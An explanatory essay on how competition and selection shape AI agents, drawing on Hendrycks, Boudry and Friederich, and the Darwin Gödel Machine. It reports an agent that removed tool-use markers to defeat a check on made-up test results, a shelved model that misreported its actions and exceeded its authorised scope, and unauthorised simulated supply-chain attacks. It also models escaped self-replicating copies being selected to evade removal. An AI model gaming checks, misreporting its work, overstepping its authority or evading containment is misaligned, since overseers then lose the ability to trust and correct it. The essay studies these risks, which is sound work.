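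Unlike most businesses, the committed agents could also lose points in most of their early exchanges without going bankrupt. A small firm that refused to deal with human buyers would lose most of its sales. A dominant retailer might survive refusing to deal with people, since its suppliers have few alternatives. The experiment also differed from a real market in that any agent could meet any other in its group, and the letters had no value of their own. It shows that a minority can sometimes overturn a convention, as in the earlier threshold model, but its percentages are a poor guide to how many firms would have to adopt agents before the rest followed.

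### How many firms have followed

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% had gone beyond experiments and pilot projects with agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%.

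The share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share experimenting with them fell from 25% to 16%. Most of the growth therefore came from organisations that had already been trying agents out. It must also mostly reflect existing companies changing how they used agents, because few billion-dollar companies appear or disappear within a year.

The flat figure for smaller organisations is only mild evidence against strong pressure to follow so far, because they may not compete directly with the large ones and a year is a short time. Software companies do show signs of being under pressure. In the survey, 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Using agents to cut costs is one of the few ways a software company can respond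 to losing those sales.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, which they describe as essentially unchanged from the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported in the previous edition. The question covers every kind of AI, so it is a poor test of how agents in particular affect earnings.

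Rising adoption with flat profits fits the example of the ten firms, where competition passed the savings on to customers. But profits could also stay flat because agents save little, as some of the productivity studies suggest, or because their running costs cancel out the savings. About 20% of respondents said such costs had limited their use of AI. Prices could help distinguish these explanations. If competition is passing on real savings, prices should fall fastest, relative to other costs, in the industries that use agents most.

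These percentages are shares of organisations, and they don't measure the agents' share of anything. An organisation with three agents in its IT department counts the same as one that uses thousands to run its warehouses. No more than about 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function.

### Agreeing not to race

If competition forces firms and states to adopt agents against their wishes, an agreement that binds all of them would remove the pressure. Schmookler's remedy was to end the anarchy between societies, though he did not claim to know what kind of world order could do that safely. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* similarly argues that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what evolution favors. For agents, such a policy might tax companies that remove human oversight heavily enough to make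 removing it unprofitable.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a world government, a superintelligent machine that nobody can challenge, or a moral code that spreads everywhere and whose followers give preference to each other. Followers of such a code would act much like the norm enforcers in Chassang's farm economy, so the code too would need enough followers before it could protect them.

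Coordination meant to limit AI agents' control share might raise it faster than competition would have, if the coordinating power were itself an agent or relied on agents to watch everybody else. A human-run singleton would avoid this, but if it were bad, there would be no rival to replace it.

Partial coordination can still help. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams usually lowers the risk, and building trust between them always does. Sanctions need more care. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares two kinds. Punishing all unsafe development reduces it where it is harmful, but also suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited everyone. Punishing only developers who break a voluntary promise to be safe reduces harmful behaviour without suppressing that beneficial risk-taking.

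In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for coordination of this kind in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. An agreement on pace is harder to reach, since a company that slows down alone loses ground. Evaluators could make such an agreement easier to check. The race model suggests that they would help by confirming that rivals keep their precautions, but might do harm by revealing how close the rivals are.

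Pacing would also leave much of the pressure to adopt agents in place, because firms can use today's agents in more departments without any new model. McKinsey's survey found that 60% of large organisations had not yet scaled agents in any department. Pacing would ease some of the pressure by delaying more capable agents, which give their first adopters a larger advantage.

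## What people select for when they choose AI systems

A firm that has to adopt agents to keep up with its rivals can still choose which agents to buy. Suppose two purchasing agents cost the same, but one never breaks the law and the other breaks it whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. If the second saves its owners more money and they rarely check how, it will spread, even though nobody intended to select for law-breaking.

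Hendrycks builds on cases like this to argue that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His first premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. His second is that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects less altruistic agents from other developers to outcompete them.

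### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks calls a system's behavior selfish if it spreads the system's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others, even without intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no malice toward the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. By this standard, an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls traits selfish if they expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI system that helps people develop successors that are more intelligent and harder to interpret.

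AI systems easily meet Lewontin's three conditions, but those conditions don't specify which traits do well. Hendrycks thinks this will depend on competition among companies and among armed forces. People check an agent's work carefully at first. After months without a correction, they come to see the checks as a waste of money and give the agent more open-ended instructions. An agent that once wrote adverts from detailed descriptions is now asked to plan the whole campaign, perhaps with a bank account and the power to hire and fire people. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors that give agents this freedom. The pressure is stronger in war, where commanders who are sure they would lose without autonomous weapons might accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

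He expects several traits to help a system spread under these conditions. Being useful helps, but so does merely appearing useful, because people reward a system for saying what they already believe. A system that is tightly built into daily operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off. A system that gathers influence and resources can do more for its owner, which encourages wider use.

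Hendrycks sees the beginnings of this in the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Large language models have abilities that their developers didn't plan and discovered only after release. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish.

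Hendrycks asks whether the mechanisms that lead many animals to help each other despite natural selection could also protect humans. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and reciprocity can sustain such help as long as both sides gain from it. He thinks AI systems far more capable than people would have as little reason to trade favours with us as we have to trade favours with ravens.

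Kinship works differently. According to a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a tendency to help relatives spreads if

r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between humans and AI systems r is practically zero, and no realistic benefit is large enough. Between two copies of the same AI system it is close to 1, so kinship would lead AI systems to favour each other. Competition between groups has a similar effect, since a group of AI systems would do better without humans unless humans contributed something to it.

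Hendrycks also does not rely on intelligent systems to work out that they should treat us well. That would protect us only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans when AI systems applied them, and the systems chose to act on them.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks expects no single remedy to be enough, so he proposes several. Developers could train systems to weigh different moral views by simulating a parliament. A view that people think has a 40% chance of being right would get 40% of the delegates, who would bargain and vote. An "artificial conscience", a module separate from the rest of the agent, would block unacceptable actions even when nobody was watching. Researchers could also search a neural network's internals for signs of deceptive plans.

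His other proposals concern whole populations of AI systems. Cooperative systems could form what he calls an AI Leviathan, an alliance against any system that tried to dominate. It would be useless if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against humans. Governments could approve AI systems before release, as aviation authorities approve aircraft. He also wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove competitive pressure, and he advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread.

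Most of these remedies would help people set the criteria for selection or stay in charge of it. Hendrycks therefore accepts that human choice could produce acceptable AI systems, but he doubts whether it can withstand competition.

### Breeding instead of blind selection

Dogs and people aren't close kin, yet most dogs are friendly to people because breeders chose which dogs had puppies. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this kind of selection in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but dog breeding meets them too, as does the evolution of wild wolves. Blind selection typically produces selfishness, and they think Hendrycks moves from the broad meaning of "natural selection" to the blind kind without noticing. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural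 and artificial selection, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich answer that this difference determines which traits win.

They borrow the "Darwinian spaces" framework, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced in 2009. It places a process on several scales instead of asking only whether it counts as natural selection. In a standard case, inheritance is accurate but imperfect, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Marginal cases lack some of these features. For example, an empire can outgrow its neighbours but does not reproduce, and most computer viruses spread at different rates but do not mutate.

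AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Most animals inherit their traits only from their parents, whereas a developer can copy a good idea from any competitor. Biologists call this horizontal transfer, and it weakens selection between family lines because an advantage in one line soon spreads to others. Developers can also make large, designed changes from one AI system to the next. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference, because engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and people decide which results to keep.

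Copying and large leaps make evolutionary forecasts less reliable, but they don't favour obedience. Companies can quickly copy a profitable design even if it harms people. The reply therefore depends mostly on foresight.

Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and people often kill a dog that attacks somebody or stop it from breeding. But breeders made some dogs more aggressive because buyers wanted that. A domesticated AI system can be dangerous in the same way. If an army keeps improving whichever AI weapons are most lethal, it fully controls their reproduction while making them more lethal.

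Domestication can also be incomplete. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay about the paper, Boudry (2025) points out that after thousands of years of breeding, dogs still bite and cattle still struggle when in distress. He attributes this to their wild ancestors, shaped by blind selection. AI systems have no such ancestors, although language models learn from the writing of people, who do have them.

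### Whether a market is blind

The two sides partly agree. Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems would probably become selfish and dangerous if they competed and copied themselves for many generations without human control. Hendrycks accepts that people might keep control over which systems spread, though he thinks this unlikely. They disagree about competitive markets, where people choose each product but nobody controls the combined effect of those choices.

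Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people kept their best animals without meaning to change the breed. A market for AI agents can work similarly, because a buyer who picks the most productive agent also picks its other traits, including those she never considered. Buyers can therefore select some traits more deliberately than others.

Boudry and Friederich test their view on two risky technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors also became safer over the decades, although early critics had predicted that competition would weaken safety standards. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

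The aviation and nuclear power examples both depend on who suffers from a failure. An airline's customers are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to avoid a careless airline, but the owner of an AI agent that cheats suppliers profits from the cheating. Households rarely know which reactor their electricity comes from, and Boudry attributes the trend in nuclear power mainly to public fear of radiation, along with regulation that he considers excessively strict. The nuclear example is therefore better evidence that governments select for safety than that customers do. Hendrycks also recommends aviation as a model, but he notes that its rules came after fatal accidents, and he wants AI rules to come before them.

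Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons why AI may be harder to control. A general AI system can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and its developers understand its inner workings poorly. They answer that a system with many uses will also face many kinds of tests, and that breeders bred crops successfully for millennia without knowing about genes, although the crops sometimes turned poisonous. They grant that both differences make it harder to build safe AI, but see no reason why either would favour selfishness in particular.

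Sometimes buyers themselves prefer harmful products. Hendrycks mentions companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos, and AI companions that people may refuse to give up even if they become dangerous. Boudry replies that companies rush to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide, and that some chatbots have become so cautious that customers find them boring. He also argues that no country, however hostile, wants weapons that turn on their makers. Boudry's points are reasons to expect selection against AI systems that obviously harm their owners, but weaker reasons to expect selection against systems that harm other people, or that harm their owners without the owners noticing.

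As a rough guide, buyers' choices alone would push in these directions:

| Trait | Does the buyer notice it? | Who bears the harm? | Likely selection by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes long tasks alone | Yes | Sometimes workers who lose their jobs | For |
| Ignores its owner's instructions | Usually | The owner | Against |
| Flatters its user | Seldom | The user | For |
| Hides its failures | Seldom | The owner | For, until somebody checks |
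| Breaks rules to its owner's profit | Sometimes | Other people | For, unless the owner is likely to pay for it |
| Attacks on its owner's orders | Yes | The target | For, among military buyers |

### Selection against traits that hide

Developers can judge AI systems only by the behaviour they observe. Hendrycks compares this to emissions tests, which Volkswagen passed by using software that changed how its engines ran when they were being tested. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people behave well when they would otherwise be punished. Hendrycks argues that AI systems that can conceal selfish aims are less likely to be switched off, so deception should become more common.

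Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has selfish aims to hide. They add that natural selection can explain the deception only if selfishness builds up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

Removing deceptive AI systems can make deception rarer while leaving a larger share of careful deceivers among those that remain. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI systems, 900 are honest, 90 deceive clumsily and 10 deceive carefully. Developers remove 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 10% of the careful ones, which leaves 900 honest systems, 9 clumsy deceivers and 9 careful ones. Deceivers have fallen from 10% of the population to about 2%, but half of them are now careful, compared with a tenth before. After another round at the same rates, about 90% of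 them are careful.

Careful deceivers have gained on clumsy ones, as Hendrycks would expect. They have not gained on honest systems. For that, deception has to pay. If developers remove a fraction d of the careful deceivers in each generation, and the survivors leave g more copies than honest systems do (g = 0.2 means 20% more), then deception spreads only if

(1 − d)(1 + g) > 1

When developers catch 10% of the careful deceivers, the survivors have to leave just over 11% more copies than honest systems. When developers catch half, the survivors have to leave more than twice as many copies as honest systems, and when they catch 90%, more than ten times as many.

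An agent can benefit from deception, for instance if it gets credit for work it only claims to have done. If developers catch most deceivers, deception must give a very large advantage for deceptive agents to spread, as in the machine economy of Ely and Szentes. But the share they catch can fall if they keep using the same test, as happened with the Avida programs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system in which every part of the selection process is visible. The system tries out changes to itself and measures the results, whereas the Gödel machine, the theoretical program it is partly named after, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

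The machine starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyses records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to produce a new agent. The language model stays the same, and only the code around it varies, including the agent's tools and working routine. The variation is directed, because each change is an attempt to fix a known weakness.

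People chose to score the agents on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. New agents join the archive if they run and can still edit code, even if they score worse than their parents. An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score, and less likely if it already has many working offspring. In natural selection, by contrast, a large family usually produces more of the next generation. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted the machine to keep exploring, and the agents in the archive cannot change it.

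The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, compared with 20% for the original agent, and 30.7% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2%. Its new features included tools for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The improvement carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

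Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. Some changes made the agents slightly more agentic, since a system that makes several attempts and chooses among them does more without its user. Selection for useful work therefore increased agency a little, with no visible increase in selfishness. The test was limited, because the agents worked in isolation, only briefly, and had little opportunity to gain anything for themselves.

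In a less reassuring side experiment, the language model sometimes made up the results of software tests it had never run, and the researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this. Their check relied on markers that the agent's code added whenever it used a tool. One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, against its instructions, so the check could not detect made-up results. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. If both agents had the same number of offspring, the one that cheated would have been more likely to be chosen as the parent of the next agent.

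The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which cheated more often when it was visible. The score could not show the cheating, so somebody had to examine what the agent had changed. The experiment supports Hendrycks's warning about badly chosen objectives, and the cheating occurred while people had complete control of copying. But the cheating agent gained only the score, and the researchers could discard it, as breeders would.

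Later systems do more of the breeder's work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that modifies them. This gives them more influence over variation. People would lose control of selection if a system could also rewrite its score or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could let the machine modify that rule.

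### Withdrawing a model

Commercial AI developers also decide which models never reach customers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company abandoned that plan in late September after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

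Here a company in intense competition selected against some of the traits Hendrycks fears, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But this is only one case, and the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes it as rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time because its models had broken into Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database. A company without that scrutiny might have set a lower safety standard.

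Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions UK AI Security Institute tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had authorised. By that measure, OpenAI's released models had become worse at staying within their authority. A minimum standard removes the worst candidates but cannot stop the models that pass it from getting worse.

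OpenAI can also shelve a model without ending its line. It says it is working on safety and alignment before it releases Astra or later models, so a corrected version could inherit nearly everything from the current one. In terms of the Price equation, any improvement would then come mostly from redesign. It makes little difference to users whether OpenAI discards a bad trait or repairs it, as long as the tests detect it.

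### Capable agents that stay obedient

Agents can become a larger share of AI systems without wanting control, as in Grace's Walmart example, because this only requires people to select for agency. A sheepdog decides for itself how to move a flock but stops when the shepherd whistles. People might similarly select AI agents that decide for themselves how to do a task but stop when told to.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Hendrycks could call an obedient agent selfish if it replaced a thousand clerks. Boudry and Friederich would not, because they define a selfish agent as one that has its own continued existence as an unconditional goal, regardless of what its designers want. Selection for usefulness makes selfishness in Hendrycks's sense quite likely, but it gives much less reason to expect a struggle for control.

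People might still get disobedience along with agency if the two traits tend to occur together. Suppose buyers reward persistence, meaning that an agent keeps working when a task gets hard, and penalise overreach, meaning that it goes beyond what they authorised. Let a be the strength of the reward, b the strength of the penalty and r the correlation between the traits. If both traits are measured in standard deviations and fitness depends on them in a simple linear way, the selection term of the Price equation gives

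change in average persistence = a − rb

change in average overreach = ra − b

With r = 0.5, persistence rises and overreach falls as long as the penalty for overreach is between 0.5 and 2 times as strong as the reward for persistence. If the penalty is only 0.4 times as strong, agents become more persistent and also overreach more, even though buyers choose against overreach. The penalty is also weaker if buyers don't notice every case. A penalty of 0.8 times the reward would be more than enough to reduce overreach if buyers noticed every case, but it drops to 0.4 if they notice only half.

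GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that the correlation is positive. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but failed to stay within its authorised scope. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised behaviour. Two versions of one model are far too few to estimate r, and better training might weaken the correlation.

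Even if people succeed in selecting against selfishness, an agent could still seek power by gathering resources only because they help with its task. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set that argument aside. To select against this behaviour too, buyers would have to recognise it as overreach, which would be hardest when the agent was otherwise doing excellent work.

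## Whether AI systems could reproduce without human choice

Buyers and developers can select against a trait only while they decide which systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves onto whatever computers they can reach without anyone deciding which ones spread, and those that leave the most lasting copies become common. Tools would hardly take part, because a tool waits for its user to choose the next step. Agents would therefore make up nearly all of this population, even if customers wanted few of them. But the population might not be able to sustain itself, or might never be more than a tiny fraction of all AI systems.

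### What an escaped population would need

| Requirement | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Copying | The escaped systems can only dwindle as people find them and machines fail |
| Inherited variation | The population may grow but cannot adapt, so a defence that works on one copy keeps working on all of them |
| Computing power | The copies are files that nobody runs |
| A way to pay | The copies run until the first unpaid bill, unless they use somebody else's computers without permission |
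| Survival against removal | Most copies disappear before they have replaced themselves |

A population needs inherited variation to evolve, but not to grow. A computer worm that never changes can still do a lot of damage before defenders recognise it. The other four requirements determine whether a population lasts, and they interact. For instance, a system that runs on stolen computing power doesn't have to pay for it, but the computer's owner has a reason to look for the system.

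### Copying against removal

Suppose that each escaped copy earns $400 a month from paid work online, that its computing costs $300 a month, and that setting up another copy costs $200. It can then afford a new copy every two months, which is a copying rate of 0.5 a month. Suppose also that defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.4 a month, so that a copy lasts 2.5 months on average. If b is the copying rate and d is the removal rate, the average copy leaves

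b/d = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25

successors before somebody removes it. The population grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Here it doubles about every seven months. If defenders raised the removal rate to 0.6, each copy would leave only 0.83 successors and the population would halve every seven months.

Income matters as much as removal. If a copy's earnings fell by an eighth, to $350, it could afford a successor only every four months and would leave 0.63 successors on average. Earnings might well fall as more copies competed for the same jobs, and the population would then stop growing without any help from defenders.

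The population could also die out early by chance. A line that starts from one copy dies out with probability d/b, which is 80% at the original rates, and the lines from ten independent copies all die out about 11% of the time. These are the same odds as in the Moran process for an advantage of 25%. But escaped copies may not be independent. If all ten rely on the same payment account, closing it removes them all at once.

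Escaped AI copies could multiply without becoming a larger share of all AI systems. Suppose they start as one in a million and grow by 10% a month, while the systems that people own and pay for grow by 5%. The escaped copies would take roughly 25 years to reach half of the total. If both groups grew by 10%, the escaped copies would remain one in a million.

### Selecting for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI may soon meet the conditions for evolution outside human control. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. They expect an ecosystem scenario to lead to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, some of which appeared among the programs in Tierra.

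The paper treats evolvability as a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, because an organism can harm a much cleverer one. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. The harm doesn't require hostility. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another of the paper's examples, the cyanobacteria whose photosynthesis changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet inhospitable to earlier forms of life.

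Müller and his co-authors consider the breeder scenario less dangerous, but they don't think farming shows it to be safe. Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the plant escape human control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because they have more of it. In terms of the earlier example of persistence and overreach, the correlation between the trait people want and the loss of control is near zero for milk and, on this view, positive for intelligence.

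In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He thinks that a desire for dominance or self-preservation has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a weak test because they can only choose moves. Coding agents routinely run commands, find faults in software and get programs to run on unfamiliar machines. These skills overlap with those an agent would need to keep copies of itself running, whatever it wants. Boudry's point about desire is more convincing, and it implies that an ordinary agent has no reason of its own to start replicating. But an escaped population can still start if a person tells an agent to copy itself. Boudry himself thinks it plausible that such systems will eventually be released,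 by accident or maliciously.

AI systems could also evolve faster than farmed plants and animals. Most organisms have to wait for a helpful random mutation. An AI system could pass on what it has learned, borrow code that somebody else wrote, or predict which change would help it survive and then make that change. These abilities could let AI systems adapt in a few generations instead of the many that blind trial and error would take.

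The Brighter Side reports three qualifications in the paper: people still maintain AI systems, deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution, and no known agent can fully replicate itself. The paper also suggests that AI could be a "major transition" in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that this is premature, because the trends the paper cites, such as growing complexity, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. The warning does not depend on this claim, since an escaped population could cause harm without being a major transition.

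### Why partial containment favours evasion

Antibiotics kill most of the bacteria they reach, and the survivors tend to be resistant. Similarly, Müller and his co-authors expect that any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI will select most strongly for whatever escapes control. A small calculation shows how this could mislead defenders.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 escaped copies, 990 are ordinary and 10 are evasive, meaning harder to detect. All of them copy themselves at a rate of 0.5 a month. With no removal, both types grow equally fast and the evasive copies stay at 1%. If defenders remove ordinary copies at a rate of 0.8 a month and evasive ones at 0.4, about 27 ordinary copies and 33 evasive ones remain after a year. The total has fallen by 94%, but more than half of the survivors are evasive. The population reaches a low of about 55 in the fifteenth month and then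 starts to grow. After two years there are about 110 copies, nearly all of them evasive.

Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research conclude that human control of reproduction has to be "absolute and complete". Such control would be enough, but defenders can eliminate a population with less. They need to remove every variant faster than it copies itself, including variants that do not exist yet. For example, if they removed evasive copies at a rate of 0.6 a month, both types would die out, even though evasive copies would make up a growing share of the population.

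A small population is less likely to produce a new variant before it dies out. Suppose defenders begin when there are 1,000 copies, all of them ordinary. At the rates above, these make about 1,700 further copies before they die out. Suppose also that a line starting from one evasive copy has a 20% chance of surviving. If one new copy in 10,000 is evasive, the chance that evasion takes hold is about 3%. If one in 100 is evasive, the chance is about 96%. But if defenders begin when there are only ten copies, the chance is about 3% even at the higher rate. Starting early can therefore offset a hundredfold increase in the rate at which evasive variants appear.

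The rate at which AI systems produce variants is very hard to estimate. Hintze pointed out that a model that copies its own file exactly produces none. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or the software around it could produce them often and deliberately. Directed variation is therefore most concerning in a population that is already large.

### Many breeders

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter, which *PNAS* published with a reply in July 2026. Much of the disagreement is about what happens when many people control copying. Anybody can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced. *Evolvable AI* argues that hobbyists, competitors and criminals then influence which versions spread, so the process resembles ecology more than animal breeding. A company might select for docility, but a social media platform might select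 for engagement and an attacker for offensive ability.

Boudry replies that crops and dogs always had many breeders. Countless farmers produced medieval wheat varieties without a central programme, often without intending to. He argues that many breeders with different tastes make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type, such as a selfish one. If criminals breed a harmful system, the harm comes from human purposes, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

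Whether selection among AI systems is blind depends less on how many people are choosing than on whether each new copy still needs someone to choose it. A thousand people who each choose a system are not selecting blindly. But someone who starts a system that copies itself chooses only once. From then on, the environment determines which copies last, even if a person wrote the original with a clear purpose. Releasing a model's weights doesn't start this process by itself, but it increases the number of people who could start it, and a developer cannot recall a file that others have downloaded.

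Boudry accepts that escaped AI systems would be very hard to eradicate, for the same reason that resistant bacteria are, but he doubts they would win. The closest precedent he finds is computer viruses. A new virus may spread quickly because defenders haven't seen it before, and some viruses alter their own code, but defenders update their software long before the virus has infected every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, either. Boudry expects obedient AI systems to hunt escaped ones, and he thinks an escaped system would threaten human survival only if it could improve itself so fast that nobody had time to respond.

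If he is right, escaped agents would persist as a small minority for a long time, and the argument that a small share leads to control would fail. But AI agents differ from computer viruses in ways that could make them either harder or easier to contain. People write most new viruses, so defenders face opponents who work at human speed, while AI agents that found new weaknesses themselves would not have to wait for people to do it. However, a virus is a small file that can run unnoticed, while a capable AI model needs far more memory and computing power, so it is easier to find and more expensive to run. Defenders would also have legal access to most of the world's computing power.

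### Precaution and the limits of testing

In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that policy has to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

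Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution counts the risks of a technology but not what people lose without it. He blames precaution for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He is more open to a narrower rule for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible. He also endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would affect hardly any legitimate business. The disagreement about precaution therefore matters much less for this ban than for more burdensome measures, such as requiring approval for every deployment of an ordinary agent.

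Müller and colleagues also argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour. Such tests can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one run in 100,000. A developer who watches 10,000 test runs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then start a million runs a day, the disaster happens about ten times a day.

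Boudry answers, as he and Friederich did to Hendrycks, that breeders managed without understanding genes. But when breeders occasionally failed, the result was one dangerous dog, which could not multiply quickly. If the rare failure is an AI agent that escapes and copies itself, each case might start a population. At the copying and removal rates in the first example, four out of five such escapes would die out by themselves, but ten escapes a day would still leave an average of two that took hold. Isolation during tests helps only if developers can tell when a system is safe to release. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the *PNAS* paper, asks whether a deceptive system might appear safe until then.

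The two sides also disagree about whether present AI systems deceive anyone. Boudry says that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, while a deployed model gains nothing from a successful lie. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whatever its origin, gives a system leverage over people that could help it gain the ability to replicate. Boudry's distinction matters for predicting what a system will try to do, but it matters less for containment, because a system that misreports its actions is harder to contain whether or not it has anything to gain.

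### What replication tests have found

Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments as evidence that the threat is close. They say AI systems have replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They add that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that they could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

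In December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that success rates on self-replication tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. The institute also said there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This conflicts with what Müller and colleagues report, unless "spontaneously" means something stricter than "without an explicit prompt".

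A model that succeeds on 60% of such tests may have a lower than 60% chance of replicating. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tasks behind its trend as "simplified self-replication". The institute's RepliBench tests cover separate skills that replication would require, in closed environments and with simulated versions of outside services where possible. UK AISI says that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. If replication took five steps and a model managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. Retrying would improve those odds, unless the first failure alerted somebody.

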